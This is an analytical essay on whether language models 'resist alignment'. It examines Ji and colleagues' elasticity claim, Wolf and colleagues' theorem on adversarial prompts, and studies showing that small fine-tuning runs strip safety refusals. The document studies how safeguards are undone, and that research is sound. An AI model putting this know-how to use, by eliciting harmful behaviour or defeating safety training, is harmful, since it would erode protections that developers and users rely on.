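# Whether Language Models Resist Alignment: The Claim and the Evidence

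## What the claim says and what it could mean

Elasticity, in research on large language models, is the claimed tendency of a model to return towards what it learned in its first and largest stage of training after a little further training. Ji, Wang and colleagues at Peking University proposed the idea in *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) to explain why the safety training of chatbots is easily undone, as other researchers had already observed. The question matters most for models whose weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) are public, because anybody can train such a model further. If a small amount of training takes it most of the way back to its state before any safety training, then a careful safety audit before release provides much less assurance than it appears to.

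### How a language model gets its behaviour

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. In pretraining, the developer runs the model on a huge body of text and adjusts its parameters so that the tokens that actually come next get higher probabilities. The resulting base model continues a text the way its training text would have continued, which may not be helpful or safe.

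All the training that follows is called post-training, and the part meant to make the model behave as its developers intend is called alignment training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model on example prompts paired with the responses it should give. In preference optimisation, people or other models compare two responses, and training makes the preferred one more likely. The best-known preference optimisation methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO). The copies of the model that developers save during training are called checkpoints.

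Suppose a model is asked for dangerous instructions and only two continuations are possible: it answers or it refuses. Suppose also that in the pretraining text such requests get an answer 80% of the time and a refusal 20% of the time, and that the base model has learned these proportions perfectly. Every response in the developer's SFT examples is a refusal, and after SFT the model refuses with probability 90%. Then somebody else fine-tunes it on a small dataset, and the probability of refusal falls to 40%. These numbers are made up to illustrate what the two main measuring tools do.

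| Checkpoint | Probability of refusing | Cross-entropy on the alignment examples | Cross-entropy on the pretraining text | KL divergence from the pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 2.32 bits | 0.72 bits | 0 bits |
| After alignment training | 90% | 0.15 bits | 2.69 bits | 1.97 bits |
| After a little more fine-tuning | 40% | 1.32 bits | 0.85 bits | 0.13 bits |

Cross-entropy is a model's average prediction loss on a body of data. For each item, take the probability that the model gave to what really came next, and then the negative logarithm of that probability. The base model gives a refusal 20%, so each refusal in the alignment examples costs it $-\log_2 0.2 = 2.32$ bits. Pretraining and SFT both push this kind of loss down. They differ in the data:

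$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PT}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\theta(x_N \mid x_0,\dots,x_{N-1})\right], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

In the pretraining loss, $x_N$ is the next token of some text and $x_0,\dots,x_{N-1}$ are the tokens before it. In the SFT loss, $x$ is a prompt and $y$ is the desired response. In both, $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters. Cross-entropy is also the average code length when the data is compressed using the model's probabilities, which is why the paper uses a theory of data compression to study alignment.

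Even a perfect model of the pretraining text has a loss of 0.72 bits in the example, because an 80/20 outcome is uncertain. Subtracting this unavoidable loss from the cross-entropy gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero for the base model and 1.97 bits for the aligned one. The unavoidable loss depends only on the data, so lowering the loss on a given dataset is equivalent to lowering the KL divergence, as Ji and colleagues point out for SFT. KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first, so it is not strictly a distance. Swapping the two distributions for the aligned model gives 1.65 bits instead of 1.97.

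### Elasticity, resistance, rebound and inverse alignment

The last row of the table illustrates the claim. After a little further training, the model has moved most of the way back towards the pretraining text and has lost much of what it learned from the alignment examples.

Ji and colleagues divide elasticity into two parts. *Resistance* is the tendency they report in base models to keep their original distribution during alignment training. *Rebound* is the tendency they report in aligned models to return towards their pretraining distribution when trained in the opposite direction. They say models with more alignment training return faster, and that the return is fast at first and slows as the model nears its pretraining distribution. They also say the effect grows with model size and the amount of pretraining data. They support these claims with a theorem, which relates the effect to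 how much larger the pretraining data are than the alignment data, and with fine-tuning experiments on open models of up to 13 billion parameters.

The formal definitions start from a third idea, *inverse alignment*. Let $p_{\theta_0}$ be the model before alignment and $p_{\theta_1}$ the model after alignment on a dataset $\mathcal{D}_a$. Inverse alignment takes $p_{\theta_1}$ back, with a dataset $\mathcal{D}_b$ far smaller than $\mathcal{D}_a$, to a model $p_{\theta_0'}$ such that

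$$\rho(p_{\theta_0'},\, p_{\theta_0}) \le \epsilon,$$

where $\rho$ is some measure of how far apart two models are in behaviour or distribution. Elasticity then exists, for a given starting model and alignment dataset, if an "algorithmically simple" operation and some such small dataset bring the model back to within a constant $\epsilon_0$ of its start.

This definition is loose because it leaves open the measure $\rho$, the constant, and what counts as simple or as far smaller. In the made-up example, with KL divergence as the measure, the last checkpoint counts as having returned if $\epsilon_0$ is 0.2 bits but not if it is 0.1 bits.

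A bigger gap is between the definition of elasticity and the paper's description of it in words. The abstract describes a *tendency* to revert upon further fine-tuning, which suggests that almost any further training will cause reversion, whereas the definition requires only that *some* small dataset does. A model that a carefully chosen dataset could reset, but that stayed aligned through all ordinary customisation, would be elastic by the definition but hardly by the abstract's description. Support for the stronger reading has to come from the theorem and the rebound experiments.

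*Language Models Resist Alignment* first appeared on the preprint server arXiv in June 2024. Later that year, Ji and colleagues presented a poster under the same title at a workshop on socially responsible language modelling research at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The full paper, with the added subtitle "Evidence From Data Compression", came out in July 2025 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) in Vienna. ACL lists it as a Best Paper award winner (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

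The same record lists a second version of the conference paper, and the arXiv versions also differ from one another. The project page from Peking University gives definitions that are the same in substance as those above, but its central theorem differs from the one in the paper quoted here, so anyone who cites the theorem has to say which version they mean.

### The findings it set out to explain

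In 2023 several groups found that a small amount of further training could make an aligned model less safe. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed this for Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Training on data chosen to do damage weakened the models' safety, and so did training on ordinary harmless data, though to a lesser extent. Yang and colleagues reported a similar weakness the same year under the name "shadow alignment", according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026).

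Developers had used thousands or even millions of examples for safety tuning, so it was puzzling that a tiny fraction of that number was enough to remove much of the effect. Qi and colleagues suggested that harmless data might do this by causing the model to forget its safety tuning, or because training a model to be helpful conflicts with training it to be harmless. Elasticity was a new possible explanation.

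The basic finding has held up since and become more specific. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on harmless datasets, producing 138 models. In 84 of these, the rate of compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points.

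The kind of data made a large difference. Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers, weakened refusal in all 21 runs on the seven main models, raising compliance by a median of 22 points. Mathematics word problems and medical exam questions mostly had little effect on refusal, although the mathematics problems raised compliance by 23 to 35 points in one model, OLMo-2-13B. Eiras and colleagues had already found in 2025 that the difference between instruction-style and task-style data matters for safety. Repeating a run with a different random seed also changed compliance, by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26.

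Each dataset in those runs supplied 1,600 examples. This is a problem for the simplest reading of elasticity, in which the relative sizes of the datasets determine how fast alignment is lost. Something about their content must also matter.

The damage also seems easy to repair. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, started with models that gave almost no unsafe answers to a set of harmful requests. In the worst case, a model fine-tuned on only 100 harmless examples gave unsafe answers to 85.7% of those requests, while accuracy on a set of science questions fell by only about 10%. A few safety examples then restored refusal. A one-way pull back towards pretraining doesn't obviously predict such a quick recovery, although it doesn't rule one out.

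Two other studies from 2026 make the size of the effect harder to state. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found that fine-tuned models sometimes respond to safety prompts with incoherent text, that automated judges are unreliable on such text, and that the conclusion about safety can change with the benchmark and the judge. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines fine-tuning on harmless data in nine languages. Compliance with adversarial requests rose fourfold in some settings, but fine-tuning in languages other than English could also cause exaggerated refusal, which is hard to reconcile with a return to the base model.

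According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers have begun releasing models with defences meant to resist tampering, and OpenAI reported that adversarially fine-tuned versions of its open gpt-oss models stayed below its thresholds for high capability. The report adds that retraining on harmful examples can still disable safeguards, and that nobody can yet say with much confidence how well the new defences work against real attacks.

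Elasticity is now one of several explanations. In its review of the field, *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists it alongside the ideas that alignment affects only the first few tokens of a response, that alignment sits in a small part of the model's parameters, and that certain features of the fine-tuning data override alignment.

These findings about refusal do not by themselves show that a model has gone back toward its pretrained behavior. Suppose that fine-tuning in the made-up example had pushed refusal down to 2%, below the base model's 20%. The model would be less safe than at 40%, but it would also be further from the pretraining text, at 0.43 bits rather than 0.13. The refusal rate would fall in either case. To distinguish a return from an overshoot, or from some other kind of damage, researchers have to compare the fine-tuned model with the base model, and most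 studies of fine-tuning and safety compare it only with the aligned model.

### Four things "resist" could mean

The verb in the paper's title can carry at least four different claims, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

The claim could mean that alignment is *hard to learn*, so that a base model would need a great deal of data before its behaviour shifted, or would never shift very far. The term "resistance" suggests this reading, but Ji and colleagues test whether training a model back towards an earlier checkpoint is easier than training it forward to a later one. That could be true even of a model that quickly learns to refuse dangerous requests.

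Alignment might be *easy to undo*. The 2023 findings bear on this meaning, which is independent of the first because people and models can both learn something quickly and lose it just as quickly. Rebound is the stronger claim that more alignment training makes the undoing faster, when one would expect it to make the result last longer. Showing that safety training is fragile therefore doesn't establish rebound. That requires varying the amount of alignment training and measuring how the speed of the decline changes.

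Alignment might also be *limited in principle*, so that no amount of training of the present kind could fully remove an unwanted behaviour. Ji and colleagues come close to saying this when they conclude that models "inherently resist alignment". Their definition of elasticity does not support that claim, because it concerns how a model changes under further training. A perfectly elastic model that is never trained again could keep refusing 90% of the time indefinitely. Whether training could ever reduce the other 10% to zero is a separate question that needs its own argument.

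Finally, a model might *act deliberately to keep its preferences* while its developers try to change them. The elasticity claim doesn't involve intention. If it is right, the effect results from the amounts of data and the way training adjusts the parameters, and it would be the same in a model with no preferences to protect. From here on, "resist" has this mechanical sense unless otherwise noted.

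## The argument that unwanted behaviour keeps some probability

One well-known argument for a limit on alignment concerns models that receive no further training. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argued that if alignment training makes an unwanted behaviour rare without removing it, the right text placed before the model's response can make it common again. Their argument uses only the probabilities that a finished model assigns to text, whereas the elasticity theorem compares the sizes of datasets. The definitions below come from the revised version that Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) published under the same title at the International Conference on Machine Learning.

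### Behaviour scores and the two-component mixture

The framework, which they call behaviour expectation bounds, starts with a function $B$ that scores any sentence from −1 to +1 on one kind of behaviour, such as politeness. The behaviour expectation of a model $P$ after a prompt $s^*$ is the average score of the next sentence:

$$B_P(s^*) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P(\cdot \mid s^*)}[B(s)].$$

A model whose next sentence scores +1 with probability 99.9% and −1 otherwise has an expectation of 0.998, which looks very well aligned.

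They then write the model as a mixture of an ill-behaved component $P_-$ and a well-behaved component $P_+$:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+, \qquad \alpha > 0.$$

This equation describes the probabilities of whole texts, as if a weighted coin toss at the start chose one of two authors, who then wrote everything. The weight $\alpha$ is the probability of choosing the bad author.

The theorem needs two more things. The ill-behaved component has to stay bad, with a behaviour expectation no higher than some negative number $\gamma$ after *every* possible prompt. The components also have to be distinguishable: as $P_-$ writes, the KL divergence between its predictions for the next sentence and those of $P_+$ must stay above some $\beta$ on average. Each sentence by the bad author then gives away, on average, at least $\beta$ nats of evidence about who is writing. (A nat is the unit of information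 for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.)

Under these assumptions, for any $\epsilon > 0$ there is a prompt that brings the behaviour expectation below $\gamma + \epsilon$, and its length in sentences need be no more than

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right).$$

### Why a short prompt is enough

The core of the proof is Bayes' rule. After a text $s$, the odds that the bad author is writing are

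$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \cdot \frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}.$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.001 and each sentence of context favours the ill-behaved component by one nat, meaning the sentence is $e \approx 2.72$ times as probable under $P_-$ as under $P_+$. The odds of the ill-behaved component start at 1 to 999. Since $\log 999 \approx 6.9$, they are about even after seven sentences.

| Sentences of context | Weight of the ill-behaved component |
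|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 2.0% |
| 5 | 12.9% |
| 7 | 52.3% |
| 10 | 95.7% |

Very little seems to happen at first, and then most of the change comes within a few sentences. If the bad component is a thousand times rarer, at one in a million, the break-even point only rises from seven sentences to fourteen. The theorem requires more than even odds, so its bound is a little higher than the break-even point, at 10.6 sentences for $\alpha = 0.001$, $\beta = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$.

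Wolf and colleagues also analyse some common protections and find that, under somewhat stronger assumptions, each only makes the required prompt longer. A fixed prompt that tells the model to behave well increases the required length by an amount roughly proportional to its own length. In a conversation, the model's own polite replies count as evidence for the good author, so the user needs more text to outweigh them. If the developer samples $n$ responses and keeps the best, the bound grows by $(\log n)/\beta$, which is 4.6 sentences for 100 responses and $\beta = 1$. A cap on prompt length could protect a model in theory, if it is below the length the attack requires.

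### Shah's objection

In the abstract of the 2023 version, Wolf and colleagues said they had proved their result for any behaviour that the model has a non-zero probability of showing. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that this can't be true in full generality and that the abstract didn't hint at the assumptions. Shah also offered a counterexample to the theorem, but withdrew it after another reader pointed out that Shah had misread the condition that $P_-$ stays bad after every prompt. Shah still thought there was very little to learn from the theorem, because if bad behaviour is possible after any prompt, and text can always supply more evidence for it, then enough evidence will make it probable.

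The objection to the abstract is right, as a simple case shows. If a model ignores its context and misbehaves in 0.1% of sentences, its probability of misbehaving is never zero, yet no prompt can raise it. The theorem doesn't apply because this model has no component that always misbehaves. The model produces three bad sentences in a row with probability one in a billion, so an always-bad component could have a weight of at most one in a billion. For four sentences the limit is one in a trillion. The limit keeps falling toward zero as the text gets longer, so the component's weight must be zero.

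The theorem requires a non-zero probability of an author who never stops being bad. This is a much stronger assumption than a non-zero probability of bad sentences, and the proof relies mostly on it.

Wolf and colleagues later qualified the claim. The 2024 abstract adds the words "within the limits of this framework", and an appendix explains that the mixture has to hold for whole sequences, not just the next response. They also loosened the definition of distinguishability, which in 2023 had to hold after any prompt and now has to hold only on average over text from the ill-behaved component. But the abstract still goes on to conclude that *any* alignment process which weakens a behaviour without removing it is unsafe against adversarial prompts, and this doesn't follow without the mixture.

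### Does training leave some probability behind?

The weaker premise, that training leaves every response some probability, is easier to defend. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, study the usual setting of preference optimisation, in which training maximises a reward $r$ minus a penalty of $\lambda$ times the KL divergence from the starting model $\pi_0$. The best possible solution has a known form:

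$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. Training to this optimum multiplies the probability of each response by a positive number. If the starting model could give a response at all, and its reward is finite, the aligned model can still give it.

Raising the probability of refusal from 20% to 90%, as in the earlier made-up example, multiplies the odds of refusal by 36, which under this formula takes a reward advantage of $\log 36 \approx 3.6$ times $\lambda$. Reducing the probability of a dangerous answer from the base model's 80% to one in a million would take about 15.2 times $\lambda$. No finite reward advantage would reduce it to zero, but a moderate one can make it very small.

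The main theorem of Monteiro Paes and colleagues sets a different kind of limit from Wolf's. They prove that the largest possible gain in average reward equals $\lambda$ times the sum of the KL divergences in both directions, which is $2.5\lambda$ for the move from 20% to 90%. This limits what training can achieve for a given departure from the starting model, but it doesn't limit what a prompt can do afterwards. In their experiments, three standard training methods (PPO, GRPO and DPO) fell well short of the optimum.

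### Do trained models behave like such mixtures?

Wolf and colleagues tried to measure their quantities in Meta's Llama models. Nobody knows how to extract the true components from a model, so as a stand-in they fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B Chat to express the opposite of a desired behaviour. For the behaviours they tried, they estimated $\log(1/\alpha)$ at 18 to 30 and $\beta$ at 5 to 20. Those estimates would put the weight of the ill-behaved component between one in 66 million and one in ten trillion. Even so, the chat model lost its alignment after roughly three sentences of the stand-in's text, close to the prediction.

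They also found that $\beta$ was about five times smaller in the pretrained model than in the chat model, and conjectured that RLHF makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to tell apart from good behaviour. If so, the two effects could cancel. For example, if $\beta$ became five times larger while $\alpha$ fell from one in ten to one in 100,000, the $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1}{\alpha}$ part of the bound would be unchanged. I put limited weight on these numbers, since a fine-tuned copy may differ a good deal from whatever is inside the original.

 

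Better evidence comes from work on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its context. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) trained small models on artificial text from five known sources, then fine-tuned them to favour one source. Small amounts of fine-tuning strongly changed the models' prior probabilities for the sources, but not what the models had learned about each one. The instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B had a lower prior for unsafe behaviour than the base version, but enough context still brought the behaviour back, as we would expect if $\alpha$ were small but positive. However, curves with no Bayesian basis fitted the data about equally well, and Arora and colleagues don't claim to have shown that language models are Bayesian.

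*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a direct test. It uses a model with two components, a target persona and everything else, to predict how often a chat model will answer yes-or-no questions in character as the number of examples grows. On held-out data, the predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B, and results were similar for Qwen, Gemma and a 70-billion-parameter Llama. The curves were S-shaped, like the values in the table above.

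Each further example counted for less than the one before, though, so the total evidence grew as a power of the number of examples, with an exponent below one. If the exponent were 0.5 and the first example were worth one nat, a component of weight 0.001 would reach even odds after about 48 examples, instead of seven at a constant rate. Wolf and colleagues allow for diminishing evidence of this kind in an appendix. The prompt needed is longer but still finite.

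Other researchers have found that models are poor at Bayesian inference. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested whether a model's predictions stay the same, on average, as it generates more data itself. Any Bayesian learner's predictions must do so when the order of the data doesn't matter. They found violations and concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, likewise report that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update beliefs in context.

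These results undermine Wolf's theorem less than one might expect. A language model assigns a probability to every text, and its prediction after a prompt is by definition a conditional probability. If the text probabilities can be split into the mixture the theorem requires, the updating follows automatically, even if the model reasons badly about evidence. It is still unclear whether such a split exists, and in particular whether bad behaviour persists once it has begun.

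Suppose a misbehaving model has a 10% chance of returning to good behaviour at each sentence. Then no component misbehaves forever, and the theorem fails for the same reason it fails for the model that ignores its context. But a prompt could still make the next sentence bad with 90% probability, so the practical danger can remain even if the theorem doesn't hold for real models.

Studies of long conversations suggest that the picture of two fixed authors is too simple. Context shifts the persona, but the shift depends on the model and the subject, and it isn't a steady accumulation of evidence. *ContextEcho* (2026) covers 23 models from ten organisations in long coding sessions, and reports that some drifted from their usual assistant persona almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. Summarising the context to shorten it did not reliably bring the persona back.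 In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), conversations about therapy and philosophy moved models furthest from the assistant persona, with no deliberate attack, while coding and writing conversations kept them close to it.

The mixture may also describe base models better than aligned ones. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) treats a pretrained model as a mixture over implicit authors, but argues that post-training removes its flexibility to adopt a persona that fits the context. This fits poorly with the larger $\beta$ that Wolf and colleagues measured after RLHF, though the two works measure different things.

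### Limits at use and limits under training

Wolf and colleagues assume that the weights are frozen. Their limit concerns what context can bring out of a fixed model, so it neither implies nor follows from elasticity, which concerns what further training does to the weights.

No prompt can make the model that ignores its context misbehave more often, but a small dataset might still return it to its pretrained state, so it could be perfectly elastic. Conversely, suppose a model fits the mixture with $\alpha = 0.001$ and its behaviour barely changes under small amounts of fine-tuning. It isn't elastic, but ten sentences of the wrong context can still bring out the ill-behaved component.

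The two effects also differ in how far they can move the model and how long they last. A fully elastic model stops at its pretraining distribution, which in the made-up example means answering 80% of dangerous requests. An ill-behaved component that always answers would raise that to nearly 100%. A prompt works only while it is in the context, and a new conversation starts again from $\alpha$, whereas fine-tuning changes the model for every later user.

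Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, training examples are evidence about the Assistant's character, much as context is. Training a model to write insecure code can therefore make it malicious in unrelated conversations, because a malicious character would write such code. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this account is. Even if it is right, it explains only how further training could make a bad character more probable. It does not predict either of the claims specific to elasticity: that the model will move back towards its pretraining distribution, and that more alignment training will make the return faster.

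This difference affects which defences work. A developer who keeps the weights private and offers no fine-tuning prevents users from retraining the model, which is the route that elasticity describes, but users can still write prompts. Limiting the length of conversations may help against those prompts, but it does not protect a model whose weights anybody can download and train.

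## The resistance and rebound experiments

Ji and colleagues tested resistance and rebound, the two parts of elasticity, in separate experiments. To test resistance, they compared training a model forward to a later checkpoint with training it back to an earlier one. To test rebound, they gave models different amounts of alignment training and then trained them in the opposite direction. The numbers below come from the paper's fifth arXiv version unless the text mentions another version.

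### Training between three checkpoints

In the resistance experiment, Ji and colleagues first ran SFT on a base model for one pass through the dataset. They divided the dataset into three equal parts and saved a checkpoint after each, so checkpoint 1 was trained on a third of the data, checkpoint 2 on two thirds, and checkpoint 3 on all of it. They then collected each checkpoint's responses to prompts that were not in the training data.

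In the last step, the researchers trained the checkpoints on one another's responses. Training checkpoint 1 on checkpoint 2's responses is forward alignment, and training checkpoint 2 on checkpoint 1's responses is inverse alignment. If inverse alignment had the lower training loss, they counted it as easier and took this as evidence of resistance.

Ji and colleagues ran the experiment on three base models from Meta (Llama2-7B, Llama2-13B and Llama3-8B) and three datasets. Alpaca is the general instruction collection mentioned earlier. TruthfulQA contains questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. BeaverTails contains questions with safe and unsafe answers. In their table of losses, "2→1" means training checkpoint 2 on checkpoint 1's responses. The table lists the three inverse directions first, then the three forward ones in the same order.

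| Dataset | Base model | 2→1 | 3→2 | 3→1 | 1→2 | 2→3 | 1→3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Llama2-7B | 0.1589 | 0.1953 | 0.1666 | 0.2018 | 0.2143 | 0.2346 |
| Alpaca | Llama2-13B | 0.1772 | 0.2149 | 0.1835 | 0.1958 | 0.2408 | 0.2345 |
| Alpaca | Llama3-8B | 0.2540 | 0.2268 | 0.2341 | 0.2573 | 0.3229 | 0.2589 |
| TruthfulQA | Llama2-7B | 0.1909 | 0.1719 | 0.2011 | 0.2069 | 0.1721 | 0.2542 |
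| TruthfulQA | Llama2-13B | 0.1704 | 0.1544 | 0.1825 | 0.1830 | 0.1640 | 0.2429 |
| TruthfulQA | Llama3-8B | 0.2118 | 0.2100 | 0.2393 | 0.2256 | 0.2173 | 0.2898 |
| BeaverTails | Llama2-7B | 0.2730 | 0.2654 | 0.2845 | 0.2809 | 0.2691 | 0.2883 |
| BeaverTails | Llama2-13B | 0.2419 | 0.2320 | 0.2464 | 0.2439 | 0.2327 | 0.2606 |
| BeaverTails | Llama3-8B | 0.2097 | 0.2008 | 0.2277 | 0.2156 | 0.2427 | 0.2709 |

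The inverse direction had the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, but the size of the difference varied widely. For Llama2-7B on Alpaca, going from checkpoint 3 back to checkpoint 1 gave a loss of 0.1666, 29% lower than the 0.2346 for the opposite direction. For the same model on TruthfulQA, the losses between checkpoints 2 and 3 were 0.1719 and 0.1721, a difference of about 0.1%. The median difference was about 8%. On BeaverTails, the only one of the three datasets mainly about safety, five of the six differences for the Llama 2 models were below 3%.

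The 27 comparisons are also less independent than they look. If the responses of checkpoint 1 are the easiest to learn and those of checkpoint 3 the hardest, all three comparisons for a given model and dataset will favour the inverse direction. It is safer to count nine results, one for each combination of model and dataset. All nine point the same way, which is still very unlikely to happen by chance, so something systematic is making the inverse losses lower.

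### What a lower loss shows

When a model $q$ trains on text written by a model $p$, its loss has two parts, the entropy of the text (its unavoidable loss) and the KL divergence:

$$\text{loss} = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q).$$

Training can only reduce the second part. A low loss can therefore mean that the model had little left to learn or that the text was predictable.

The made-up example from earlier, in which the base model refuses 20% of dangerous requests and the aligned model refuses 90%, shows how misleading this can be. If we train the base model on the aligned model's responses and training succeeds completely, the loss falls from 2.12 bits to 0.47. If we train the aligned model on the base model's responses with the same success, the loss falls from 2.69 bits to 0.72. By the standard of the experiment, this model would be easier to move forward than back. But we assumed nothing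 about how fast the model learns in either direction. The final losses differ only because a 90/10 split is more predictable than an 80/20 one.

Ji and colleagues found lower losses in the inverse direction, which would happen if the earlier checkpoints wrote more predictable text. This is plausible because a model early in fine-tuning might give shorter or more repetitive answers, though its text could also be less predictable. The obvious control is to measure each checkpoint's loss on its own responses, which estimates $H(p)$, and subtract it.

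The published losses allow a rougher test. If the second part of the loss were the same in both directions for any two checkpoints, only the predictability of the text would differ. In each row, the difference between checkpoints 1 and 3 would then equal the difference between 1 and 2 plus the difference between 2 and 3. For Llama2-7B on Alpaca, the sum is 0.0429 + 0.0190 = 0.0619, close to the actual difference of 0.0680. In two other rows, Llama2-13B on Alpaca and Llama3-8B on BeaverTails, the two figures also agree to within 15%.

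The explanation fails on TruthfulQA, where the difference between checkpoints 1 and 3 is more than twice the sum of the other two differences for all three models. Some of this may be noise, because the table has only one number for each run, and some may arise because KL divergence depends on direction. Still, predictable text could account for most of the effect in some rows but clearly not in others.

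### The later checkpoint has been there before

A fairer comparison uses the same text in both directions. Checkpoint 1 moved forward and checkpoint 3 moved back by training on checkpoint 2's responses, so the entropy of the text cancels out when their losses are compared. Checkpoint 3 had the lower loss in eight of the nine rows, by a median of about 0.016. The exception is Llama2-13B on Alpaca, where checkpoint 3 had a loss of 0.2149 and checkpoint 1 had a loss of 0.1958.

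This is better evidence for an asymmetry than the comparison in the paper, but there are two ordinary reasons to expect it. Checkpoint 3 was trained from checkpoint 2 and has probably kept most of what checkpoint 2 had learned, whereas checkpoint 1 has never been in that state. Checkpoint 3 may also be closer to checkpoint 2 than checkpoint 1 is, even if equal amounts of data separate them, because a model often changes most at the start of fine-tuning.

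Closeness to the target seems to matter in these data. When the target was checkpoint 1, checkpoint 2 had a lower loss than the more distant checkpoint 3 in eight of nine rows. When the target was checkpoint 3, checkpoint 2 had a lower loss than checkpoint 1 in seven of nine.

The second of these results weakens an argument in the paper's appendix. Ji and colleagues consider whether ordinary transfer learning, in which a model uses what it learned from one task to learn another, could explain resistance. They reason that if it could, checkpoint 2 should learn from checkpoint 3 more easily than checkpoint 1 does. Using Alpaca as their example, they say the results do not support this. They are right about Llama2-13B and Llama3-8B on Alpaca, but checkpoint 2 did learn more easily for Llama2-7B on Alpaca and for every model on the other two datasets, as expected if transfer learning were the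 explanation.

The biggest omission is that none of the 27 comparisons uses the base model as a starting point or a target, even though resistance is supposed to be a property of base models. All three checkpoints have already had some SFT, so going from checkpoint 3 back to checkpoint 1 brings the model closer to an earlier stage of alignment training, which may or may not bring it closer to the pretraining text.

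A better test would add the base model and a checkpoint that the model has never passed through. One could train two copies of checkpoint 1 on different parts of the data, then train one copy toward checkpoint 1 and, in a separate run, toward the other copy, with the two targets matched for KL divergence and entropy. If returning to checkpoint 1 were easier, that would show an advantage for states the model has been in before. Showing elasticity would also require evidence that the model returns more easily to the base model than to other earlier states. Repeating the runs with different random seeds would show which of the smaller differences are real.

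I think the experiment supports the conclusion that later checkpoints usually learn an earlier checkpoint's behaviour a little more easily than earlier checkpoints learn a later one's. It doesn't show that base models resist alignment.

### The rebound experiment

Rebound is the more surprising half of the claim, and the experiment testing it bears more directly on how long safety training lasts. Ji and colleagues first trained the base versions of Llama2-7B and Google's Gemma-2B on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 positive examples. They then trained each resulting model on 100, 200, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 negative examples and measured its behaviour.

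Ji and colleagues used two tasks. In the first, the model continued film reviews from the IMDb dataset, given only the first two to eight tokens of each. Favourable reviews were the positive examples and unfavourable reviews the negative ones. The model's score was the share of its continuations that a sentiment classifier labelled positive. In the second task, the model answered questions from BeaverTails, with safe answers as the positive examples and unsafe answers as the negative ones. Its score was the average rating its answers received from a cost model, which is trained to rate how harmful a response is.

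Models with more positive training started with better scores, and their scores fell faster when negative training began. The decline then slowed and levelled off. Ji and colleagues attribute the fast initial decline to rebound, because the model is then far from its pretraining distribution, and the levelling off to resistance, because the model is by then close to that distribution.

A faster decline is not very informative by itself. Suppose every 100 negative examples remove half of the distance between a model's score and a floor of 10%. A model that starts at 90% falls to 50%, losing 40 points, while a model that starts at 70% falls to 40%, losing 30. The same rule applies to both, but the first model falls faster because it starts further from the floor. Its score still remains higher than the other model's throughout.

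Ji and colleagues report that negative training reversed the order of the models' scores, leaving those with more positive training below those with less. A higher starting score alone cannot explain a lower final score. If the result holds up, additional safety training can leave a model less safe after an attack than it would otherwise have been.

One possible explanation has nothing to do with pretraining. The positive and negative examples came from the same datasets, so a model trained on 10,000 favourable IMDb reviews also learned a lot about how IMDb reviews look. It may then need fewer unfavourable reviews to learn to write them, because only the sentiment is new. Similarly, a model trained on 10,000 safe answers from BeaverTails learns the kinds of questions and the style of answer that the unsafe examples will use.

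*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2026) gives some reason to take this seriously. It finds that safety weakens more when the data used for safety training is similar to the data used for later fine-tuning. Low similarity reduced the harmfulness score by up to 10.33%. In the rebound experiment, the positive and negative examples are about as similar as opposite kinds of data can be. Researchers could test how much familiarity contributes by taking the negative examples from a different source, or by giving some models extra neutral reviews in place of positive ones.

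The levelling off also has two possible explanations. A model trained on 2,000 unfavourable reviews may stop changing because it is close to its pretraining distribution, or because it has learned to write unfavourable reviews and has little left to learn. Its sentiment score should settle near the base model's in the first case, but could settle well below it in the second. The score can therefore help to distinguish these explanations only if it is compared with the base model's, and even a match would not show that the two models write similar text.

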